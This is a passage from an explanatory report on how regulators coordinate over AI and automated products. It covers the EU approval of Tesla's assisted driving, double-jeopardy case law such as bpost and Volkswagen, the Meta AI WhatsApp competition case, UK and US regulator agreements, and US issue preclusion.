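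The group's point is reasonable because different software does not make Dutch drivers less prone to boredom than American drivers. Different monitoring might keep them more attentive, but outsiders have little way to judge that. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla asked for the European safety file to stay sealed. Other approval authorities receive the file, so they can question the RDW's conclusion in a way the public cannot.

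### Which countries accepted it

Eleven other member states had accepted the Dutch approval by late November. Lithuania, Estonia and Denmark were the first, followed in June by Belgium, where Tesla still had to pass some tests (Shahan, 2026, *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium*). Croatia, the Czech Republic, Finland, Latvia, Slovakia and Slovenia had joined them by 13 November (Herger, 2026, *Tesla FSD Now Permitted in 11 European Countries*). Italy followed about a week later (Chen, 2026, *Tesla’s assisted driving system gets the green light for rollout in Italy*).

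The countries that hesitated have explained themselves better than most of those that accepted:

| Country | Position | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Undecided in June, accepted on 10 November | Speeding, overtaking on winding roads, taking back control on slippery ones |
| Sweden | A transport authority recommended in April voting against EU-wide approval | The system can exceed speed limits |
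| France | Opposed in July, announced its own tests in September, promised its vote in December | Speed and driver monitoring |
| Germany | Pressed for changes; transport minister backed EU-wide approval in October | Among the countries whose concerns Tesla addressed |

Traficom's explanation from June is the most detailed. It viewed the system positively overall and accepted that the software often makes safer decisions than a human driver, but it had doubts about the driver's role. Active monitoring by the driver is the main protection against the system's mistakes, and a driver whose hands are in their lap has to reach for the wheel first, possibly while it is turning. On an icy road at high speed, that delay could matter. Finnish highways also have bends and hills that block the cameras' view, and the system was programmed to overtake there.

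None of this shows that the RDW got its tests wrong. A system can be as safe as its competitors on Dutch roads but less safe than them on winding Finnish roads, which is a good argument for letting countries check a new technology before an approval binds them. The argument about speed is different, because speeding is not specific to Finland or Sweden.

The RDW had approved a setting that let drivers set the system to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. Tesla argued that the software sometimes misreads the limit, and that a car strictly obeying the limit could disrupt faster traffic. Traficom replied that the setting also made deliberate speeding possible. The Swedish transport administration wanted Sweden to vote no unless Tesla switched the setting off, according to trend.at's *Schweden zweifelt an Teslas Fahrerassistenzsystem FSD* (2026).

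### How a refusal changed the product

In early November the RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a cut in the speed margin from 50% to 10%, as Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. Tesla also tightened its driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving under pressure from France, Germany and other countries, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), a Reuters report.

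Finland accepted the approval a week after the RDW announced the changes. Formally, the RDW still decided what the provisional approval allowed. But it had already found the version with the 50% margin safe enough, and Tesla changed that version because other countries could withhold their acceptance and their votes. Under ordinary type approval, those countries would have had to accept the car first and then prove something was wrong with it.

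Because of this freedom, several authorities spent months examining the same file, even though Traficom counted only about 6,500 Finnish cars able to use the system, or 0.24% of the country's passenger cars. Drivers in neighbouring countries also ended up with different rules for the same car. Drivers can no longer set the system to exceed the detected speed limit by more than 10%, but it is hard to know whether this lower margin has made it safer, because no authority has published a comparison of the two versions.

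### The vote on 15 December

Countries decide separately whether to accept the approval at home and whether to vote for it in Brussels. Finland's acceptance did not commit it to vote in favour, according to BriefTea's *Tesla driver-assist system now legal in Finland*. Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Germany's minister supported EU-wide approval, although Germany was not among the countries that had accepted the approval at home by mid-November.

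Traficom had expected the committee of member states to vote in October, but the committee is now due to meet on 15 December. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) cites a Commission spokesperson for the postponement. Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Most of the countries that have accepted the system are small, so their votes would not be enough without those of some of the largest countries.

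France's vote is therefore important. Its transport minister announced on 4 December that France would vote in favour, and his ministry asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the Commission has also required further safety changes before EU-wide approval. The version the committee approves may therefore differ from the one the RDW tested in April.

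If the Commission authorises the approval, countries that voted against it will have to accept it. Sweden could then restrict the system only through the ordinary safeguards, by showing a serious risk or a breach of the rules. Tesla would still choose when to activate the system in France and on which cars, as Loupia (2026) notes in *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE*.

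If the Commission refuses, the RDW must revoke the provisional approval six months later, and the acceptances in other countries lose their basis. Cars that Tesla built under the approval before the revocation may still go on sale in countries that accepted it. Article 39 does not specify whether Tesla would have to switch the software off in cars already on the road. It requires revocation only if the Commission refuses authorisation, so another postponement would leave the provisional approval in place.

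A favourable decision would require the Commission to adapt the general rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Other makers could then sell similar systems without an exemption. Traficom gave this as a reason for taking particular care over the approval, which for now concerns only Tesla's cars.

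## Does one regulator's case stop another from opening its own?

Cruise paid three separate penalties for not telling authorities that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. In the EU, a company in that position could invoke *ne bis in idem*, the double jeopardy rule, which bars authorities from trying or punishing someone twice for the same acts.

One regulator's case often does not stop another from opening its own. Two regulators can punish the same conduct under different laws if they coordinate and the total penalty is proportionate, and either can still order the company to withdraw a dangerous system. Under competition law, however, national authorities lose their own cases when the European Commission opens one, as happened this year with Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp.

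### The postal company with two fines

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *bpost* (2022). The Belgian postal company bpost changed its discounts in 2010. Firms that collect mail from many senders had earned discounts on their total volume, but bpost now counted each sender's mail separately. In July 2011 the Belgian postal regulator fined bpost €2.3 million for discriminating against these firms. In December 2012 the Belgian competition authority fined it almost €37.4 million because the same discounts kept out competitors and tied large customers to bpost.

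A Brussels court annulled the postal regulator's fine against bpost in 2016 because it found no discrimination. bpost argued that this acquittal also barred the competition authority's fine, and the dispute reached the CJEU.

Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects people and companies from a second criminal case once a final decision on the merits has acquitted or convicted them. A regulator's fine can count as criminal even if national law calls it administrative, depending on the nature of the offence and the severity of the possible penalty.

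The Rome court that annulled Italy's fine on OpenAI over ChatGPT never examined whether the company had broken the GDPR. Its judgment would probably not count as an acquittal, even once final, so it should not stop Ireland's privacy authority from opening a case about the same conduct.

### Are the facts the same?

The second case must also concern the same facts. Earlier competition rulings had also required both laws to protect the same interest. Under that test bpost would have lost quickly, because postal law opens up the postal market while competition law protects competition generally. The CJEU dropped this condition. The test is now whether the two cases concern the same company and events that are "inextricably linked together in time and space".

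Similar facts are not enough to stop a second case. This threshold is higher than in the *Meta* privacy ruling, under which a competition authority must follow a privacy authority's decision on the same or similar conduct. The first decision might therefore bind the second authority on a point of privacy law without protecting the company from a second fine.

### When a second penalty is still allowed

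If the facts are the same, a second case limits a fundamental right, and the authorities need a justification. The law must provide for both cases, under different legislation with different objectives. The Court added these conditions:

- Clear and precise rules let the company foresee which conduct could lead to two cases, and that the authorities will coordinate.
- The authorities do coordinate sufficiently, and they act within a short time of each other.
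- The second authority takes any earlier penalty into account, and the total corresponds to the seriousness of the offences.

The CJEU left the Brussels court to apply these conditions, but its comments favoured the competition authority. It said that a Belgian law on cooperation between the two regulators would be a suitable framework for coordination, and that decisions almost 17 months apart were close enough, given how complex competition cases are. The second fine was about 16 times the first, but the Court did not consider this disproportionate in itself.

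The test is reasonable but hard to apply in advance. The Court conceded that a full assessment is possible only afterwards, because nobody can judge how well two authorities coordinated, or the total penalty they imposed, until both have finished. A company facing a second investigation must therefore defend itself without knowing whether that investigation is lawful.

### Sugar in Austria and diesel cars in Italy

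In *Nordzucker*, which the CJEU decided on the same day, the two authorities applied the same law in different countries. Germany's competition authority had fined the sugar producer Südzucker €195.5 million over a cartel. Its decision mentioned a telephone call in which Südzucker and its competitor Nordzucker discussed the Austrian market. The Austrian authority then brought its own case, based partly on that call.

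The Court allowed this unless the German decision already covered the cartel's purpose or effects in Austria, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022) explains. Austria's Supreme Court later found that the German decision did not cover these, according to the law firm Binder Grösswang's *Follow up*. The German authority had mentioned the call only in passing, to support its case about Germany. The facts were not the same, so the Austrian court did not need to ask whether the authorities had coordinated.

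This reasoning applies only partly to AI. If the Dutch and Spanish authorities both fined the Spanish company over its hiring assistant, each could point to rejected applicants in its own country. But if the offence is a failure to check the training data for bias, the company committed it once, wherever the applicants live. The company would then have a better argument against a second fine than Südzucker did.

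Coordination was central to the advice the CJEU received in the *Volkswagen* case. In August 2016 the Italian competition authority, the AGCM, fined two Volkswagen companies €5 million for unfair commercial practices. They had sold diesel cars with illegal "defeat devices" that made emissions look lower in tests. A German public prosecutor later fined Volkswagen. The German decision became final on 13 June 2018 because Volkswagen paid and waived its right to challenge it, according to Climate Case Chart's *Italian Competition Authority v. Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft and Volkswagen Group Italia S.p.A*. The Italian fine was then still before the courts.

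The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2023 that a final decision bars other criminal proceedings on the same facts, even if those proceedings began first (*The principle ne bis in idem applies to penalties*, 2023). Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, who advised the court in the case, had concluded that Italy could not penalise Volkswagen again without sufficient coordination between the two countries' proceedings. *Spotlight ECJ*, in the legal journal eucrim, summarises the outcome as a bar on the Italian fine.

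The order in which decisions become final matters more than the order in which authorities act. A company could therefore have a reason to accept a small fine quickly and then use it to challenge a larger one still under appeal. Authorities can largely remove that incentive by coordinating, because the larger fine may then stand despite the smaller one.

### Two fines for the same training data

Suppose the Spanish privacy authority fines the company behind the hiring assistant in 2028 because it collected CVs without a lawful ground. The Spanish market surveillance authority then wants to fine the company under the AI Act because it never checked those CVs for bias. Both cases concern the same data, but collecting CVs unlawfully and failing to check them for bias are different acts, so the double jeopardy rule probably doesn't apply. The company could still argue that both acts were part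 of one training project.

The company would have a stronger case if both authorities fined it because it could not show where the CVs came from. Under the GDPR, it must be able to show that its use of personal data is lawful. Article 10 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage their training data properly, including its origin. One missing set of records would then have led to two fines, and the authorities would have to meet the conditions in *bpost*.

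Article 99(7) of the AI Act helps regulators show that the company could foresee a second fine, because legislators clearly expected some companies to receive two. When an authority decides whether to impose a fine and how large it should be, it must consider, as appropriate, fines that other authorities have already imposed on the company under other laws for the same activity or omission.

The article doesn't set a formula. If the privacy fine was €2 million and the market surveillance authority thinks the missing records warrant a fine of €3 million, it does not have to subtract the first from the second. But if it ignored the first fine, the company could challenge the total as disproportionate.

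Coordination is harder to predict. For the hiring assistant, the AI Act requires the market surveillance authority to share documents with privacy authorities and cooperate with them on risks to fundamental rights. The symptom checker falls outside the rule on sharing documents, so its maker could argue that it had no clear rule from which to expect coordination. The general duty of sincere cooperation might be enough, but it is much less specific than the Belgian law in *bpost*. A market surveillance authority that waited until 2032 to act on a 2028 privacy fine would also struggle to describe the two cases as a coordinated response.

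The company might also dispute that the two laws have different objectives, because the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety. The authority could answer that Article 10 is also meant to produce systems that work properly, which is not the purpose of the GDPR.

X could raise similar objections if the Commission and Ireland's privacy authority both fined it over Grok. The two regulators opened their cases 22 days apart, which weakens any objection about timing. The rule may not apply at all, because a missing risk assessment under the DSA and a missing impact assessment under the GDPR may be separate omissions.

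### What the second authority can still do

The double jeopardy rule limits punishment but does not bind the second authority to the first one's finding. In *bpost*, the Brussels court had ruled in a final judgment that the discounts did not discriminate, but the competition authority could still find, on the same facts, that they shut out competitors.

A final fine also does not prevent another regulator from ordering a withdrawal on safety grounds. If the market surveillance authority finds that the hiring assistant marks down parents, it can order the company to correct or withdraw it, even if the privacy authority has already fined the company over the same training data. Such an order is meant to prevent harm, so it would not normally count as a criminal penalty, even if the lost sales cost the company more than a fine would.

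A fine also doesn't cover what the company does next. If it paid the privacy fine and then trained a new version on another batch of unlawfully collected CVs, that would be new conduct, and the authorities could punish the company again.

### When the Commission takes the case

A company that wants to avoid a second investigation needs a rule that removes the other authority's power. Article 11(6) of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main regulation on enforcing competition law, is one example. Once the Commission opens formal proceedings, national authorities can no longer apply EU competition law to that case. If a national authority is already working on the case, the Commission must consult it first but does not need its consent.

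This differs from the AI Office's exclusive competence, which exists before anyone opens a case. A national competition authority has full power until the Commission acts, so it can start first and then lose the case. This happened to the AGCM with Meta AI, the assistant Meta added to WhatsApp in March 2025:

| Date | AGCM | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Opened a case about the pre-installation of Meta AI | |
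| November 2025 | Added Meta's new terms, which shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp | |
| December 2025 | Imposed interim measures | Opened a case about access for rivals, covering the European Economic Area (EEA) except Italy |
| April 2026 | Lost its power over the case | Extended its case to Italy |
| June 2026 | Announced on 8 June that it had closed its case | Ordered Meta on 9 June to restore free access |

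The Italian Competition Authority (AGCM) had opened its investigation "in close cooperation" with the European Commission. The Commission at first left Italy out of its own case because the AGCM was already investigating there, according to *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*. Under Article 11(6), the AGCM kept its power in Italy because the Commission's case covered only the other countries.

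Under *Nordzucker*, the double jeopardy rule would probably not have stopped both authorities from fining Meta, provided each punished only the effects in its own territory. But they could have disagreed about whether the same terms were an abuse, and Meta might have had to run WhatsApp differently in Italy and France.

Meta's terms banned rival general-purpose assistants from 15 January 2026. In March it let them back in for a fee, which the Commission provisionally considered equivalent to the ban. On 15 April the Commission extended its case to Italy. The AGCM then "lost jurisdiction", according to MLex's *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (2026). Article 11(6) doesn't specify what happens to a national authority's interim measures when it loses jurisdiction over a case, so the status of Italy's measures after 15 April is unclear. Any gap in protection ended in June, when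 the Commission's order took effect.

The European Commission's interim order requires Meta to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access to WhatsApp. The order is based on the Commission's own conclusion that Meta "at first sight" abused a dominant position (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The AGCM's earlier measures did not bind the Commission, even though both authorities saw a risk of irreparable harm to competition.

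Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta said it would appeal the order, which lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029. The Commission has since published the full decision, in which it rejects Meta's argument that technical pressures justified excluding rivals, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a final decision, so no authority had definitively found that Meta broke competition law. The Italian case remains closed.

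The AGCM closed the Italian case because the Commission was now examining the same issue in Italy, as Armellini (2026) reported in *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*. But the AGCM had also been investigating whether Meta imposed its assistant on users by pre-installing it, whereas the Commission's announcements describe a case about access for rivals. Unless the Commission also takes up pre-installation, Article 11(6) may have ended that part of the investigation without another regulator continuing it.

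The AGCM also acted faster, imposing interim measures more than five months before the Commission did. It started alone and the Commission brought Italy into the wider case later, so Italian users got early protection and Meta ended up with a single set of rules. That worked because the two authorities cooperated; the Commission could have included Italy from the start.

Article 11(6) applies only between competition authorities, so a privacy authority could still investigate what Meta AI does with people's messages.

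## What do agreements between regulators commit them to?

Most regulators that share responsibility for an AI system have no law like Article 11(6), which settles who handles an EU competition case, so they write their own agreements. These commit them to share information, talk to each other and sometimes let one of them act first.

| Arrangement | Legal force | If two regulators want the same case |
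|---|---|---|
| Forum of four UK digital regulators, 2022 terms | None | No rule |
| Memorandum between the UK privacy and competition regulators, 2021 | None; a statement of intent | No binding rule |
| UK regulations on shared competition powers, 2014 | Binding law | They agree, or the competition authority decides |
| Memorandum between the FDA and the FTC, 1971 | Cannot change either agency's statutory powers | FDA leads on labelling, FTC on most advertising |
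| Joint statement by four US agencies on automated systems, 2023 | None | No rule |
| Memorandum between four Australian digital regulators, 2026 | An agreement, not a statute | Coordinated responses |

None of the six agreements is known to require one regulator to accept another's finding. Even the British competition regulations determine only which regulator takes a case.

### The British forum

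The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Ofcom and the ICO founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) joined as a full member in April 2021. Rijo (2026) explains in *DRCF* that the ICO formally became the Information Commission this September, with the same functions, but the old initials are still in use. The founders' work already overlapped in 2020. The DRCF's launch document, *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, lists protecting consumers as a responsibility of all three.

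The DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022) commit its members to developing a yearly work plan, providing people and money for joint projects, and pooling their expertise. One objective is to enforce their separate rules coherently. But the terms don't require members to warn each other before opening a case, and they contain no rule on who should lead if two members want to investigate the same company.

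If members disagree within a joint project, a senior official sponsoring it tries to resolve the matter first. Directors from each regulator can also step in. The chief executives rank above both and should decide unanimously. Even a unanimous decision does not override a member's own decisions and "cannot direct or compel" the member to do anything. A member can leave the forum with at least three months' notice.

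Suppose the company behind the symptom checker adds a feature that buys health insurance for British users. The ICO wants the company to delete users' conversations after a week, while the FCA wants it to keep them as a record of how it sold each policy. The chief executives could discuss the conflict, but the forum couldn't decide which demand the company should follow.

A legal duty to keep the records could justify keeping them, as with a retention order from the AI Office, so much would depend on whether the FCA's record-keeping rules apply to the company and what they cover. The FCA is the obvious authority on that, and the ICO would need a good reason to disagree, but the terms of reference do not oblige the ICO to accept the FCA's answer.

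The QRF, a British forum for regulators preparing for quantum technology, has adopted almost the same wording. It is also voluntary and gives its members no formal advice or direction.

### Memoranda and the limits on sharing

Pairs of forum members also have memoranda with each other. The ICO's memoranda with other regulators typically commit each side to alert the other to possible breaches of the law the other enforces, and to consult the other on issues that could have significant implications for it. Problems go to a named contact in each organisation. Rijo reports that the ICO and the CMA updated their memorandum in 2021 to enable information sharing.

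A memorandum cannot authorise officials to share information that a statute requires them to keep confidential. Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 makes it an offence for the CMA to disclose many kinds of business information unless an exception applies, and the Data Protection Act 2018 restricts ICO staff in a similar way. So if the ICO asks the CMA for an AI company's internal emails, the CMA must have a legal basis for handing them over.

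Australia's regulators face the same limit. The Digital Platform Regulators Forum brings together the competition and consumer authority, the media authority, the privacy regulator and the eSafety Commissioner. In June 2026 they signed a memorandum on sharing information, monitoring platforms and coordinating their responses to scams, privacy breaches and other risks. AdNews' *Regulators join forces on digital platform oversight* (2026) notes that the regulators will share information only where the law permits.

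Legislators can turn a promise to consult into a duty. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, for example, Ofcom must consult the ICO when it prepares its codes of practice for online services, though it can still disagree with the ICO's advice.

The best-known test of cooperation between the ICO and the CMA was Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser. These cookies let advertisers follow people across websites, so removing them would have helped privacy. But other advertising companies feared that Google, which has plenty of its own data, would gain an advantage over them.

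The CMA worked with the ICO on the case and in February 2022 accepted legally binding commitments from Google to address the competition concerns before removing the cookies. Google later decided to keep the cookies, and the CMA released it from the commitments in October 2025. By cooperating, the regulators avoided giving Google contradictory orders, but they did not have to decide what would happen if the ICO considered the cookies unlawful and the CMA considered their removal an abuse.

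### Shared competition powers

Several British sector regulators, including Ofcom and the FCA, can enforce competition law in their own sectors alongside the CMA. Parliament did not leave them to sort out the overlap by memorandum. The Competition Act 1998 (Concurrency) Regulations 2014 set out what happens when more than one of them could take a case:

1. The regulators concerned try to agree which of them should handle it.
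2. If they cannot agree within a reasonable time, the CMA decides.
3. Once one of them has the case, the others may not use the same competition powers on it unless it is transferred.
4. The CMA can take the case over if it considers that this would promote competition for the benefit of consumers. It normally has to do so before the regulator sends the company its formal objections.

Suppose a mobile network makes its own AI assistant hard to remove from customers' phones. Ofcom wants the case because it knows the telecoms market, and the CMA wants it because it is already looking at other assistants. If they cannot agree, the CMA can decide to take the case itself. Ofcom might reasonably find this unfair, but the decision ends the dispute, and the network faces one competition investigation.

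Three of the forum's four members therefore have a way to settle who runs a competition case. The ICO does not share these powers, so the CMA cannot use the regulations to take over or stop a privacy investigation.

Parliament could extend the scheme to privacy, but it would work less well there. Ofcom and the CMA apply the same competition law, so one investigation can replace two. The ICO enforces privacy law, so if it took over a case about the network's assistant and the CMA had to stop, nobody would check whether the network had abused its market position.

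### Labels and advertisements in the United States

In a 1971 memorandum, the FDA and the FTC divided their work by subject. The FDA has primary responsibility for regulating the labelling of food, drugs, devices and cosmetics, and the advertising of prescription drugs. The FTC has primary responsibility for regulating the truth of other advertising for these products. Congress later gave the FDA power over the advertising of certain restricted devices.

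The memorandum also provides that both agencies should start proceedings against the same company only in highly unusual situations where the public interest clearly requires two cases. Neither the British forum's terms nor the 2023 American statement on automated systems has a comparable clause.

If the symptom checker were sold in the United States, the FDA would lead on its instructions and the FTC on a television advert. It is less clear which agency would lead on the company's website. Labelling under American law includes written material that accompanies a product, and the FDA has treated companies' websites as labelling. The website's claim that the checker "finds heart attacks other apps miss" could therefore count as labelling, advertising or both.

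The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the marketing of memory supplements in 2017 and found that the two agencies' different roles were not clear to everyone, particularly for marketing on the internet. It recommended that the agencies explain their roles better. The audit is useful evidence because it comes from neither agency, but it concerned confusion about who was responsible and did not establish how often the two had reached contradictory conclusions.

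The division also does not make a company immune from the other agency. Thompson Medical, which sold the pain-relief cream Aspercreme, argued in the 1980s that the FTC should have left the matter to the FDA, which was still reviewing drugs of that kind. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 1986 and upheld the FTC's order, so the FTC did not have to wait for the FDA's finding.

Sometimes the agencies act together. Starting in March 2020, they sent joint warning letters to companies selling unproven treatments for Covid-19, and each relied on its own statute. This works well when both already think a company's claim is false.

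### The letter on personal AI agents

The British forum's most visible work on AI this year concerns personal agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping on someone's behalf. An agent that compares loans, reads its user's email and recommends its maker's products could interest all four regulators in the forum. On 30 October 2026 they published the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to these agents and how the regulators will keep collaborating.

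On 16 November the regulators sent a joint letter to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the minister for AI. The letter was meant to update ministers on this coordinated work and set out what the regulators expect of companies launching agents (DRCF, 2026). The regulators acknowledged that some companies had approached them early and constructively, but added that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, read this as a warning to the large technology companies to talk to regulators before launching.

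The complaint matters because a company that is open with the ICO and evasive with the FCA can leave them with different understandings of the same product, and they might then disagree without realising why. Cruise's regulators had a similar problem when they depended on the company's account of its crash. A voluntary forum can fix this kind of problem because regulators don't need binding powers to compare what a company has told them.

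Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the UK eight days after the letter. The ICO, the CMA and the FCA each published a statement as it went live. Faisal (2026) called this "a rare joint show of force" in *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day*. The statements were joint mainly in timing, since each regulator wrote about its own law.

The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) concerned only data protection. Before the launch, the ICO had told Meta that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary scheme under which the ICO will monitor the technology and receive reports on it. The ICO did not approve Muse, and it stressed that Meta remains responsible for complying with the law. The statement did not mention sharing Meta's reports with the other regulators. Such sharing would be the most useful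 thing for the forum to arrange.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what the regulator expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Stan (2026) reported in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a company that calls itself a technology provider may still need the FCA's authorisation. Even if a year of monitoring convinced the ICO that an agent handled personal data properly, the FCA could still decide that its maker was providing financial services without a licence.

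These four regulators are understandably concerned with consumers, but Loosemore noted that people will also use agents to deal with public services. To his knowledge, nobody senior in government had published a position on that, and no agreement among the four can fill the gap.

### Quick cooperation and its limits

The DRCF's members present its lack of legal status as an advantage, saying it lets them respond quickly to developments. The joint statement, the letter and the responses to Muse support this, since all appeared within four weeks and a statutory body might have taken longer. The FCA could also join the forum in 2021 without an act of Parliament.

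In December 2021, a House of Lords committee called the forum "a small step in the right direction" and recommended giving it a statutory basis, an independent chair and "the power to resolve conflicts between its members". According to Rijo, the government refused in March 2022 because a body that could direct regulators might make their independence and accountability less clear.

The forum cannot break a deadlock, and a regulator determined to go its own way can do so. But a board with power to resolve conflicts would need some basis for choosing. If the ICO believed that privacy law required deleting data and the FCA believed that financial law required keeping it, the board would have to either interpret both laws, as a court normally would, or decide which interest mattered more, as Parliament normally would.

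The evidence on what the forum has achieved comes largely from the forum itself. In its first annual report, the DRCF described how Ofcom and the ICO had jointly approached companies about video-sharing platforms and children's data. It later piloted an AI and Digital Hub, where companies could get free, informal advice from several regulators at once, and reviewed the pilot in *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025). A small company saves time if it has to explain its product only once. But because the advice is informal, it presumably would not stop a member regulator from reaching a different conclusion in a later investigation.

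A count of duplicated investigations and contradictory decisions before and after 2020 would be better evidence, but no independent audit of that kind appears to exist for the forum. No serious deadlock between its members has become public either. That could be because early conversations work, or because the regulators keep their disagreements private and quietly drop cases that might cause trouble, and outsiders could not tell which.

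Another weakness is that an agreement may leave each regulator to act separately. In the US, the FTC, the consumer-finance regulator, the employment-discrimination regulator and the Justice Department's civil rights division issued a joint statement on bias in automated systems in April 2023. They agreed that existing laws covered such systems, and each pledged to enforce them under its own powers, but they did not divide up cases or say how disputes would be resolved.

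The agencies' priorities then changed. In January 2025 the employment regulator removed its AI guidance from its website. In April the president told agencies to give low priority to enforcing the rules on disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal because it disadvantages one group, even unintentionally. Those rules are the most likely to cover a hiring assistant that marks down parents. The 2023 pledge gave applicants no way to insist on enforcement, because agencies can usually abandon promises that aren't written into legislation.

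Agencies have continued to coordinate on individual cases. The same month, federal prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, both charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app. They alleged he had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand. The prosecutors' case was criminal and the SEC's was civil, so each agency still had to prove its own case.

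Joint cases like this are easy for the authorities because they agree about what happened. But if the ICO and the FCA gave the symptom checker's maker incompatible orders, and the forum's chief executives could not persuade either regulator to change its order, the company would have to challenge at least one of the orders in court.

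## Do courts treat a regulator's finding as settled?

A judge faced with two incompatible orders first has to know which of the regulators' conclusions can still be disputed. In the United States, a finding can bind the losing side if both sides contested it properly, but regulators make most AI safety findings without such a contest. In the EU, a final competition decision binds the courts that award damages in the same country. The EU has no such general rule for privacy or AI safety findings.

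If a national authority relies on a finding by an EU body, a national court can annul the national decision, but only the EU courts can declare the EU body's finding invalid.

### Findings that the loser cannot reopen

Under the American doctrine of issue preclusion, a party that has fairly contested a point and lost cannot contest the same point in a later case if the first decision depended on it. Unlike pre-emption, issue preclusion does not help a company whose product a regulator approved without a dispute.

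Courts developed the doctrine for their own judgments, but it can also cover agency findings. In the US Supreme Court case *United States v. Utah Construction & Mining Co* (1966), a contractor that had built a facility for the Atomic Energy Commission wanted more money and time. The contract made the agency's findings of fact final. After the agency's appeals board ruled, the contractor sued for breach of contract and disputed the same facts.

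The US Supreme Court held that the contractor could not reopen the board's factual findings by renaming its claim. It added that this was consistent with issue preclusion, because the board had acted in a judicial capacity, the facts were relevant to questions properly before it, and both sides had been able to argue their case. Courts have since used these conditions to decide whether other agencies' findings are binding.

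In a later trademark case, B&B Hardware, which used the name SEALTIGHT, opposed Hargis Industries' attempt to register SEALTITE. The Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, part of the federal trademark office, agreed with B&B that customers were likely to confuse the names. Hargis did not ask a court to review that decision, according to Faegre Drinker (2015). B&B also sued for infringement, and argued in that suit that Hargis could no longer dispute that confusion was likely.

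In *B&B Hardware, Inc. v. Hargis Industries, Inc.* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board's finding that two trademarks were likely to be confused could bind Hargis in court. When Congress authorises an agency to resolve disputes, courts presume that Congress expected issue preclusion (the bar on relitigating a decided issue) to apply unless the statute indicates otherwise. The board's procedures were largely the same as a court's, and registration mattered enough for both sides to take the contest seriously. But the finding binds only if the board and the court considered materially the same uses of the trademarks. Justice Ginsburg stressed that many of the board's decisions would not meet this condition.

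Few findings about AI systems come out of a contest like this:

| Finding | Did both sides contest it before a neutral decision-maker? | Could it bind the company later? |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA clears a symptom checker through the 510(k) process | No | No |
| Cruise recalls its robotaxis | No, Cruise itself decided that there was a defect | No, though it is useful evidence |
| Texas settles with Pieces Technologies over its error rates | No, and Pieces denied wrongdoing | No |
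| The California DMV finds Tesla's marketing misleading | Yes, before an administrative judge | Possibly, on the marketing claims, once the finding is final |

Software updates make preclusion even less likely. If an agency found after a full hearing that version 3 of the symptom checker missed too many heart attacks, and a patient then sued over version 5, the company could argue that nobody had examined the retrained model. The patient would have to show that the update left the problem essentially unchanged.

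### One government with several agencies

Preclusion normally applies only to someone who took part in the first case, which raises the question of whether two federal agencies count as the same participant.

In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), a federal commission had determined that a producer's coal was bituminous, and a court had upheld that finding. The finding exposed the producer to a 19.5% tax on its sales because it had not joined the industry's code. The producer sued to stop the tax commissioner from collecting the tax, but the US Supreme Court held that the earlier judgment had settled that the coal was bituminous. The Court reasoned that officers of the same government count as one party if the officer in the first case had authority to argue the point for the government.

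The rule can also work against the government. The law journal comment *Administrative Law-Res Judicata-Effect of Judicial Decision Against One Federal Agency* describes another 1940 case, in which a company sold worming capsules for poultry called "Gizzard Capsules". The government tried to have some packages condemned for false claims and lost. The FTC then ordered the company to stop making the claims in its advertising. A federal appeals court held that the underlying issue was the same and that the FTC could not reopen it.

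When the US government loses on an issue in court, the ruling binds it only in later cases against the same opponent. In *United States v. Mendoza* (1984), Mendoza, a Filipino applicant for citizenship, relied on an earlier ruling in favour of 68 Filipino war veterans, which the government had not appealed. The US Supreme Court let the government argue the issue again because Mendoza had not been part of the veterans' case. Otherwise, the first court to rule on an important public question would settle it for everyone, and the government would have to appeal every loss.

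Private companies do not have this protection, so a new opponent can sometimes use a company's earlier loss against it. But the government is bound by an earlier loss when it faces the same opponent again. In *United States v. Stauffer Chemical*, decided the same day as *Mendoza*, the US Supreme Court stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from relitigating whether Stauffer had to let private contractors inspect its plants, because the company had already won a ruling on that question for one plant.

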